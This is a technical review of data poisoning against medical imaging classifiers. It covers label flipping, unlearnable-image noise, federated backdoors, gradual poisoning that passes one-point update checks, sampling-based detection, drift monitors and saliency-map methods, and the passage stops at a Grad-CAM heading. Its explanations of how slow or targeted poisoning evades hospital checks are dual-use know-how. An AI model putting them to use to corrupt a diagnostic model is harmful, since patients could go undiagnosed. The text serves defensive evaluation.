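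With half the labels in PathMNIST randomly wrong, accuracy reached 93.8% during ordinary training but averaged 52.3% over the last passes. The network first learned the real pattern, which most images of a class still shared, and only later memorised the individual errors. A developer who picked the stopping point using a validation set with equally bad labels would still have got 93.0%, or 76.3% with plausible errors at the same rate. Random errors are also easier to tolerate with nine classes than in a normal-or-abnormal classifier. The wrong labels in PathMNIST are spread over eight other classes, so the right label is still by far the most common, whereas with two classes a 50% error rate leaves nothing to learn.

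An attacker who can compute gradients can do more harm by flipping fewer labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that chooses the label flips that disrupt training most. Flipping 5% of labels reduced accuracy or made training unstable, but the attack was not tested on medical images.

Flipping labels in a single class can do severe harm with even fewer flips. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars made a vehicle classifier misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Those 48 labels were 0.5% of the training set, but trucks made up only about 3% of it, so roughly one truck in six had a false label. A medical equivalent would be relabelling films of a rare disease as normal.

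Neither chest X-ray study tested label flips in only one direction. If an attacker changes a share r of the "diseased" labels to "healthy" and leaves the healthy labels alone, the formula becomes p' = (1 − r)p. With r = 0.3, only films with a true probability above 71% would score above the 0.5 cut-off. Recall could fall while the order of the films, and so the AUC, stayed the same.

### Images altered to prevent training

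Some hospitals hesitate to publish scans because companies might train commercial products on them. One proposed solution is to add noise that turns the scans into unlearnable examples. Tests of this method are the best available evidence of how altered pixels can affect medical models.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation*, tested three kinds of noise on twelve medical datasets. They altered the whole training set and tested on clean images. They don't name the network they used. They report chest X-ray results only for error-minimising noise, which makes the label easy to predict from the noise alone. The table gives percentage accuracy after training with this noise for some of the datasets.

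| Dataset | Clean | Noise at 8/255 | Noise at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 87.8 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 72.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 80.7 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 84.6 | 46.2 | 73.1 |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT) | 90.0 | 78.1 | 67.3 |
| ChestMNIST (chest X-ray) | 94.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 82.0 | 76.7 | 70.5 |

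Liu and colleagues call their chest X-ray results surprising and conclude that their protection does not work well on these images. Noise bounded at 8/255 lowered performance on CheXpert by only 5.3 points, while noise with the same bound reduced performance on PathMNIST almost to chance.

Accuracy is a poor measure for some of these datasets, however, and AUC or recall would have been far more informative. ChestMNIST labels each NIH film yes or no for fourteen diseases, and about 95% of those labels are "no". A model that always answered "no" would score about 94.8%, the same as the clean model. If Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over the fourteen labels, as is usual for this dataset, the fall to 71.0% comes mostly from false alarms and doesn't show much about how many diseases the model missed. The apparent recovery on BreastMNIST at the larger bound has a similar explanation. About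 73% of its test scans are not malignant, so a model that called every scan harmless would score 73.1%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Unlearnable Examples*, also found that existing noise works poorly on medical data. They attribute this to sparseness, meaning that much of a medical image carries little diagnostic information, so they concentrate the noise on the regions that matter. Sparseness could explain why the 2023 noise worked less well on abdominal CT and chest X-rays than on tissue slides, which have detail almost everywhere. But chest X-rays also differ from slides in colour, the number of diseases one image can show and the subtlety of their signs, so sparseness may not be the main reason.

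Newer work has caused much larger losses on three-dimensional scans. In *VoxShield*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease. They trained a 3D U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on MRI scans of brain tumours and CT scans of abdominal organs, with every training scan altered by at most 4/255. The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match.

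| Noise added to the training scans | Brain tumours, Dice | Abdominal organs, Dice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Error-minimising noise | 69.3% | 57.1% |
| The 2021 adversarial poison of Fowl and colleagues | 68.4% | 45.7% |
| An earlier method designed for medical segmentation | 40.2% | 26.3% |
| VoxShield | Below 0.001% | 6.8% |

A 3D network combines neighbouring slices of a scan and relies on anatomy changing smoothly from one to the next. VoxShield disrupts this by adding noise whose texture changes abruptly between slices. Noise computed with one network also harmed others, reducing the Dice score from 83.2% to 9.0% for one and from 80.7% to 3.1% for another that includes a transformer.

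A chest X-ray is a single flat image, so it lacks the structure this method disrupts. But the older poisons were a poor guide to the worst case. They left most of the brain-tumour performance intact, while a method designed around how these networks process scans removed all of it. Someone might design a similarly damaging method for chest X-rays.

All of these experiments altered every training image. A few clean images might prevent most of the damage, as they do with ordinary photographs, but mainly in the classes those images belong to. *ARMOR* (2025) tested photographs in ten classes, perturbing every image in some classes and none in the others. Accuracy fell to between 3% and 51% on the perturbed classes, depending on the method, and stayed above 92% on the others.

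### One hospital among several

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. A central server sends every hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains them further on its own patients and returns the new weights, and the server combines them, usually as an average:

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is its number of images and n is the total. The server then sends out the average and the process repeats, so one dishonest hospital influences the model in every round.

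*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals training a shared model over 50 rounds. The hospitals trained only a final classifier on top of the frozen image layers of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. A compromised participant then inserted a backdoor. The table gives results for plain averaging (FedAvg) and for FedProx, which penalises a hospital's weights for moving far from the shared ones. The FedProx figures are for the weakest of three attack settings, and the FedAvg figures are the same in all three.

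| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, FedAvg | 90.12% | 33.24% | 70.78% |
| Abdominal CT, FedProx | 76.08% | 61.28% | 50.20% |
| Bowel tissue, FedAvg | 84.74% | 18.69% | 99.93% |
| Bowel tissue, FedProx | 75.45% | 76.00% | 50.65% |
| Kidney cells, FedAvg | 58.96% | 32.07% | 100.00% |
| Kidney cells, FedProx | 45.99% | 44.96% | 99.84% |

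Fime and colleagues measure the attack's success by the last column. But with plain averaging, the attack mostly seems to have broken the model. About 32% of the kidney images belong to the largest class, so a model that always chose that class would have a clean accuracy of about 32%. If that class was also the attacker's target, the trigger would appear to work 100% of the time while having no effect. The bowel-tissue result has the same pattern. A real backdoor doesn't reduce clean accuracy, as in the FedProx result on kidney cells.

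The FedAvg results are therefore better described as a severe availability attack. Any hospital that tested the shared model on its own patients would notice accuracy falling from 90% to 33%. FedProx limited the loss of clean accuracy, but its models were less accurate to begin with.

The experiment provides little evidence about how much poison an attacker needs. Fime and colleagues don't state what share of the data the compromised hospital altered, and FedAvg gave identical figures at all three strengths, which suggests that even the weakest was more than enough. With five equal hospitals, each has a fifth of the weight in the shared model, compared with a fiftieth in a network of 50. None of the datasets contained chest X-rays. The paper also reports accuracies close to zero for several other attacks, but those appear to be evasion attacks on the finished model, so they aren't evidence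 about poisoning.

### Do a few hundred samples suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model no matter how large its training dataset is. If this applied to general accuracy, it would contradict most of the results above.

They ran no attacks themselves and based the claim on other people's experiments. For convolutional networks, they report success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images, citing BadNets. They describe the tests as laboratory benchmarks on variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, with "some medical imaging datasets". For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, they mainly cite a 2018 paper, published about two years before vision transformers appeared, though they refer to further sources in a supplement. The idea that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as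 the dataset grows comes largely from *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025), which is about language models.

Success in their table is the percentage of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's answer. It measures how often the backdoor works, not how much general accuracy falls. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured both in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and altered 400 of them, a number within Abtahi's range. When they added a small white square to those 400 and changed their labels, a logistic regression model gave the attacker's answer for 98.6% of images with the square. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.1%, the same as without poison. When they instead gave 400 images random false labels, accuracy fell to 87.7%.

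A backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset, because no clean image contains the trigger. Clean images therefore provide no evidence against the link between the trigger and the false label, however many there are. But similar films with correct labels counteract a flipped label on an ordinary chest X-ray, and their number grows with the dataset. In Gündel and Maier's training set, 250 flipped labels would be 45% of the total. In a set of a million films they would be 0.025%, and by the formula above, a film that certainly shows disease would still have a 99.975% chance of the right label.

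Abtahi and colleagues attribute the constant number of poisoned samples needed to repetition. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples expose the network to the false pattern 750 to 1,250 times. But the network trains on every clean sample just as many times, so repetition alone can't make the share of poisoned samples irrelevant. A better explanation is that no clean samples contradict the false pattern, which limits the claim to cases where that is true.

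It may not even apply to the paper's own hypothetical scenario, in which an insider poisons a pneumonia detector with 250 to 300 altered images among a million, causing it to miss the disease in one demographic group. The trigger is whatever the network can detect about the group, so it is present in every X-ray of its members, including the correctly labelled ones. If the group made up 5% of the collection, the network would learn from 250 poisoned X-rays and almost 50,000 correctly labelled ones with the same trigger. An attacker could avoid this by adding an artificial mark, but would then have to get the same mark onto the X-rays of later patients.

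## What changes when the poison arrives a little at a time?

Gradual poisoning spreads the harm over successive updates to one model, so that no single update looks bad. A hospital that compares each new version only with the previous one can miss a ten-point loss of accuracy, because it never sees a drop of more than one point. Drops that small are hard to measure, and an average over all diseases can hide a loss of accuracy on one of them. However, clean data in later updates often repairs earlier damage, which makes the attack harder to sustain.

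### A rising dose and a series of updates

Gündel and Maier trained a separate model at each share of flipped labels, so no single model was poisoned gradually. The AUC fell step by step as the share rose. This kind of experiment measures how much harm a given poisoned share does, but it can't show whether damage builds up from one update to the next, whether clean data repairs it, or when a hospital would have noticed.

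To measure the effect of gradual poisoning, researchers have to keep updating one model and record its performance as they go. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) did this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, where 50 simulated participants trained a shared classifier over 200 rounds, with five taking part in each round. The malicious participants relabelled one class as another, for example dogs as cats. When they stopped after 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly and ended with about the same recall for the targeted class as a clean model. When they started at round 75 and continued, the result depended mostly on who took part in the last few rounds. Recall for the targeted class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on a set of clothing pictures, when the final round included at least one malicious participant than when it included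 none.

A simple formula shows how harm and repair might balance. Let D be the damage in percentage points, a the damage that each poisoned update adds, and c the share of existing damage that the clean data in each update repairs:

new D = (1 − c) × old D + a

The damage levels off at a/c, where a is the damage each update adds and c is the fraction of existing damage it repairs. If each update adds one point and repairs a fifth of the existing damage, the total never exceeds five points, and five clean updates after the attack ends would cut it from five to 1.6. If nothing gets repaired, the damage keeps adding up. Real networks won't follow this formula exactly, but it explains why an attacker who stops early may achieve nothing.

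The speed of repair varies. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) also describes clean rounds correcting early poison on CIFAR-10, but there the effects of later poisoning could last for 30 to 50 rounds. A round is a short period of training, so these figures can't be converted into months of hospital updates.

Spreading the poison out does not necessarily make it stronger. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), attackers relabelled circles as donuts over 50 rounds, with little effect unless they relabelled most of the circle images. The network's image layers were frozen, so repeated averaging gave roughly the same model as training once on everyone's pooled data, and only the poisoned share mattered. In a case like this, going slowly mainly gives the attacker a better chance of avoiding detection.

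### How a one-point limit allows a ten-point loss

Suppose a hospital accepts any update that loses no more than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the previous release. Ten updates that each lose one point will all pass, and accuracy will fall from 90% to 80%. If the hospital instead compares every update with the original 90% and tolerates a loss of two points, the second update passes at 88% and the third fails at 87%.

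In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, the newest may be much worse than the first after several generations. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for medical AI. Its test accepted an update if it improved either recall or specificity (the share of healthy patients that the model clears) and lost no more than five points on the other. The simulated developer kept proposing models that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching the two each time. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update improved one of them. When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they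 had started.

Feng and colleagues were thinking of manufacturers who simplify a product or overfit it by accident. But they placed no limits on what the developer could propose, so the result should also hold for an attacker.

A fixed baseline can miss a decline that follows an improvement. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy that compared them only with the first version did about as badly as one that approved everything, because a model that had risen far above the baseline could fall back to it without being rejected. With a two-point tolerance, a classifier that had improved from 90% to 94% could lose six points before the policy rejected an update. Comparing each update with every version approved so far avoids this, and Feng and colleagues found that these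 policies controlled the creep.

Repeated tests also give a bad update more chances to pass. If a test wrongly approves a harmful update 5% of the time, an attacker who submits ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. Statistical corrections exist, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier ones assume the patient population never changes.

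### Small losses and sampling error

The alarm at the third update assumes that the hospital knows each version's accuracy exactly. In practice it has to estimate accuracy from a limited number of films, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of films. For 500 films at 90% accuracy, this is 1.3 points. If the hospital used 500 new films for each test, an undamaged classifier would score below 88% about 6% of the time. One that had really fallen to 87% would still score 88% or more about a quarter of the time.

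The number of films needed for each of two separate tests, one per version, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Fall in accuracy | Films needed per test |
|---|---|
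| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |

A test of 500 films has about a 17% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%. Each extra film needs a reading from someone trustworthy, so few hospitals could test every update on enough films to detect a one-point loss. Another reason to keep a fixed baseline is that the gap between the current version and the original grows with every bad update, while the sampling error stays about the same. A hospital with 700 films per test can't reliably detect a single one-point loss but would probably detect five such losses combined.

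Testing both versions on the same films makes a difference in accuracy much easier to detect, because only the films on which they disagree contribute to it. Suppose the old version classifies 450 of 500 films correctly and the new one 440. If each version was tested on a different 500 films, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Now suppose both were tested on the same films, and the new version got 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

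If the two versions disagree on 4% of films, detecting a fall from 90% to 88% with 80% power takes about 780 films in total. If they disagree on 10%, it takes about 1,950. The hospital has to keep the old version, and keep the test films out of the training data and away from anyone who might tamper with them.

### How an average hides one disease

Suppose 3% of the test films show a particular disease, and poisoning cuts the classifier's recall for it from 90% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 × 45 = 1.35 points, about one standard error in a test with 500 films. Detecting that drop in overall accuracy would take about 8,200 films per test. Testers who measured recall for the disease instead could detect the poisoning with only about 20 films of the disease per test, or roughly 670 randomly chosen films.

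Tolpegin and colleagues saw a more extreme case. When 40% of participants relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell from 69% to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so the lost recall alone should have lowered accuracy by about seven points. The drop was presumably smaller partly because the model no longer mistook cats for dogs.

Testing each disease separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one about half the time. Separate tests also require enough films of each rare disease, which a random sample may not supply. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) similarly recommends that every subgroup of tissue images be large enough for a meaningful result.

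Some of the groups that matter have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on the NIH chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.87. A radiologist sorted the cases by whether the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are the patients in danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients. Nobody had attacked this model, but the overall AUC would also help hide an attack that lowered performance further for untreated patients. Hospitals often lack the records needed to find such groups, a problem that *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses.

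An update can also damage abilities that the hospital can no longer test if it has deleted its old films. Methods that train a model on successive batches of data often restrict access to the older data for privacy or storage reasons. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used variants of a handwritten-digit dataset to show that poison introduced while a model learns a new task can lower its performance on a chosen earlier one.

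### Build-up that accuracy does not reveal

All of these checks depend on damage appearing in the classifier's performance as it happens. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) gradually poisoned a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping its accuracy near normal, then cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% with a single update.

Two years later, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, proposed a way to detect this kind of build-up. The defender saves an older version of the model and runs each incoming training image through both the old version and the current one. An attacker who tailors poison to the current weights has not tailored it to the old ones, so the two versions should disagree more about a poisoned image than about a clean one. The disagreement is

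D = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

where the sum runs over the classes, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two versions give to each class. If the old version puts the chance that a film is abnormal at 90% and the new one puts it at 80%, D is 0.04. If the new one puts it at 30%, D is 0.79.

How well D separates poisoned images from clean ones depends on the age of the old version. With a ResNet and a version saved 28 passes through the data earlier, the average D was 4.02 for poisoned images and 0.73 for clean ones. With a version saved four passes earlier, the averages were 0.73 for poisoned images and 0.43 for clean ones. With VGG-11, another convolutional network, the two averages were close together until the gap reached 28 passes, and the clean average was sometimes higher.

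When D exceeds a threshold, the defence changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the model's loss, the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. It stops once D falls below the threshold, so most clean images barely change. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent after training on a stream of clean or poisoned batches. It compares this correction with ordinary training, adversarial training, and gradient clipping, which caps how far one batch can move the weights. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

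| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | SVHN, clean | SVHN, poisoned | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4 | 50.4 | 93.4 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 32.6 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 75.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 75.3 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 49.5 | 44.4 |
| Correction guided by D | 84.7 | 77.3 | 94.7 | 88.8 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

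The correction gave the best result on all three poisoned streams, but it beat gradient clipping by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. Clipping is much simpler, and it was more accurate on two of the three clean streams. The correction has its clearest advantage over adversarial training, which lowers accuracy far more when there is no poison.

Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about D and tries to keep it low to avoid detection. Under ordinary training, the strictest version of this constraint reduced the sudden drop in accuracy from 30 points to 5.4 points.

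How well the method would work in a hospital is uncertain. In these experiments, the poisoning lasted one to nine batches of 100 images before the training loss reached a preset limit, whereas a hospital might update its classifier every few months. D also rises for clean images as the model becomes more different from its old version, so the defender has to keep raising the threshold. An attacker who worked slowly enough might stay below it.

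*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses models that learn from a series of datasets with a penalty for moving too far from what they learned before. It proves that no defence for such models succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed fraction of the datasets with changes of unlimited size. Defence is possible if each attack can add only limited noise, or if attacks are infrequent, since checking each dataset against others can then expose the poisoned ones. A hospital can't control how often someone attacks, but it can reject films or labels that differ too much from what it expects.

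### Attack or ordinary change?

A classifier's performance can also decline because its patients or scanners have changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prevalence shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common, from covariate shift, in which the images change, for example because of a new scanner or a different mix of men and women.

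Their software compares recent images with a reference set, using both the classifier's outputs, which respond to changes in prevalence, and general image features from a network trained without labels, which respond to changes in appearance. It then estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the features again. Any remaining difference suggests that the images themselves have changed. With about 500 recent images, the software correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts, averaged across chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

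Roschewitz and colleagues did not consider attacks, and their method would miss label flipping because it does not use the labels of the new images. It might register altered pixels as a covariate shift, but it would register a new scanner the same way.

Drift alarms are also an unreliable sign of harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. The drift detector picked up the change in the films after a delay, but the classifier's average AUC stayed stable. When the researchers simulated a rise in the share of male patients, samples of 500 films never gave a significant result, and samples of 4,000 gave one only when the increase reached 40%. A small provider could need months to collect 4,000 films.

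In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a change to a classifier can trigger an alarm without doing harm. They changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm all six times, and one that tracked the outputs never did. An alarm from the feature monitor is a reason to test the classifier again, but it is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

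Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, state that existing drift detectors cannot tell a real change from a malicious one. They suggest looking at the pattern over time, because real change should become more common in the data, while an attack may come and go and usually affects a small part of it. This seems right for a clumsy attacker, but one who slowly raised the poisoned share would produce the steady growth they expect from real change. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, drift alarms did not match the samples whose labels the attacker had flipped.

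A better way to tell poisoning from an ordinary change in the data is to have independent radiologists reread some of the newest training films. If a new scanner or a new group of patients caused the decline, the labels should still match the films. If many labels are wrong, the cause is bad labelling or an attack. An attack is more likely if the errors all come from one contractor or all turn one disease into "normal", although a misunderstood instruction could produce the same pattern. Rereading won't help if the attacker altered pixels and left the labels correct.

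The hospital can also run the old and new versions of the classifier on recent films with trustworthy labels. After an ordinary change, a version retrained on the new data should usually do better on those films than the old one. If it does worse, the new training data may be poisoned. This test works only if the hospital runs it before the new version replaces the old. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can fake a drift to force a model to adapt to false data. A system that automatically retrains on the newest films after every drift alarm could therefore train on the attacker's data.

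## What do saliency and attribution maps measure?

An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to one of a model's outputs. A heatmap, or saliency map, displays these scores as colours. Attribution methods define contribution differently, so they can produce different heatmaps for the same X-ray and classifier. In principle, a heatmap can reveal poisoning that makes a classifier rely on the wrong part of an image, but it is much less likely to reveal poisoning that changes the classifier's answer while leaving it relying on the right part.

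### Gradients

The simplest method measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score S for one class and computed the size of its slope with respect to each pixel x:

M = |∂S/∂x|

A large value in a gradient saliency map means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives a value for every pixel. The fast gradient sign method uses the sign of the loss's slope at each pixel to decide which way to change it, while the saliency map shows the size of the score's slope. These slopes are closely related because the slope of the loss is the slope of the score multiplied by p − y, the predicted probability minus the label, which is the same for every pixel in the image.

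A model with two inputs, a and b, might have the output f = 3a + ab, which is 5 at a = 1 and b = 2. The slope there is 3 + b = 5 with respect to a and a = 1 with respect to b, so the gradient is (5, 1). The gradient gives the effect of a small change in either input, but it doesn't divide the output of 5 between them.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a local attribution. A global attribution measures an input's effect compared with a baseline, such as zero. In their example, a model predicts a person's future capital from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is larger for the second investment, but if the person put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the prediction and the second only 10,000.

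The gradient can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a large white patch on a lung might push some of a network's internal values to their limits. Making the patch slightly lighter or darker would then not change the output, and the heatmap would be blank there.

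Gradient maps usually look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slopes can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise:

M̂ = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad's best-looking maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. On a film with 256 grey levels, 10% noise has a standard deviation of about 26 levels, while many of the poisons in the experiments above changed pixels by at most 8 levels. A SmoothGrad map may therefore not describe how a classifier responds to changes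 that faint.

### Dividing the output among the pixels

Multiplying each pixel's value by its slope turns the gradient into a rough global attribution:

credit for pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

As Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*, this input×gradient method estimates how much the output would change if the pixel became zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the pixel's value changes to zero. In the example, the method gives (1 × 5, 2 × 1) = (5, 2). These values add up to 7, although the output is only 5, because the method counts the joint term ab, which is worth 2, once for each input.

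A pixel with a value of zero gets zero attribution, however important it is. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. On a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung appears as a dark area without the usual lung markings, and the darkest pixels in that area would get almost no attribution. If the developer has rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1, the mid-grey pixels disappear from the map instead.

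Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, fixes the overshoot. The user chooses a baseline image x', often a black one, and the method fades gradually from the baseline to the real image. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the inputs along the path are a = α and b = 2α. The slope with respect to a is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and a changes by 1, so its credit is 4. The slope with respect to b is α, which averages 0.5, and b changes by 2, so its credit is 1. The two credits add up to 5.

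The credits add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Software approximates the average, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough to get within 5% of it. The map has a value for every pixel, which can make it hard to use. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025), a study of prostate tissue slides, describes Integrated Gradients maps as often granular and difficult to interpret.

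The map also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gets a score near zero and contains no signal. A black image meets these conditions for many photograph classifiers, but on an X-ray black can mean air, which is sometimes a sign of disease. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x'ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a collapsed lung would again get too little credit.

### Hiding parts of the image

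Occlusion measures what happens to the output when something covers part of the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The credit for a region R is

f(x) − f(x with R covered)

One study covered parts of photographs to test whether a network was recognising the object or its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely label.

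Occlusion works without access to the network's weights, but its map can't show detail much finer than the square. It is also slow, since moving a 64-by-64 square across a 224-by-224 image in steps of eight pixels requires 441 runs of the model. The square's size also affects the result. In a test by Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject.

In the two-input example, setting a to zero lowers the output by 5 and setting b to zero lowers it by 2. The total of 7 is too high, as it was with input×gradient. Occlusion can also understate an input's contribution. If f is the larger of a and b, and both equal 1, then setting either one to zero changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The same could happen with a film that shows pneumonia in both lungs, because covering one lung leaves enough evidence in the other.

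Shapley values solve both problems by hiding every possible combination of regions. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For an image with M regions, the credit for region i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here S is a set of regions other than i, |S| is the number of regions in it, and f(S) is the output when only those regions are visible. The sum runs over every such set. The result is the same as revealing the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in the output when region i appears. In the example, revealing a first adds 3, and then b adds 2. Revealing b first adds nothing, and then a adds 5. The averages are 4 for a and 1 for b.

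| Method | Credit for a | Credit for b | Total (output is 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input half, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Both divisions add up to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective".

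*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits to features, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model increases that feature's effect.

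This result leaves open what it means for part of an image to be missing. SHAP replaces hidden values with an average over other data, so its credits depend on which background images the user supplies. If the model is a weighted sum of pixel values, a pixel's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. A poisoner's mark would therefore get no credit if it appeared in every background image, and would keep 99% of its credit if it appeared in 1% of them.

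The exact calculation is also impractical for images, because even 50 regions can be visible or hidden in about 10¹⁵ combinations. Software therefore tests a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts specific to neural networks. It often groups neighbouring pixels into patches too, which makes the map coarser.

### Grad-CAM

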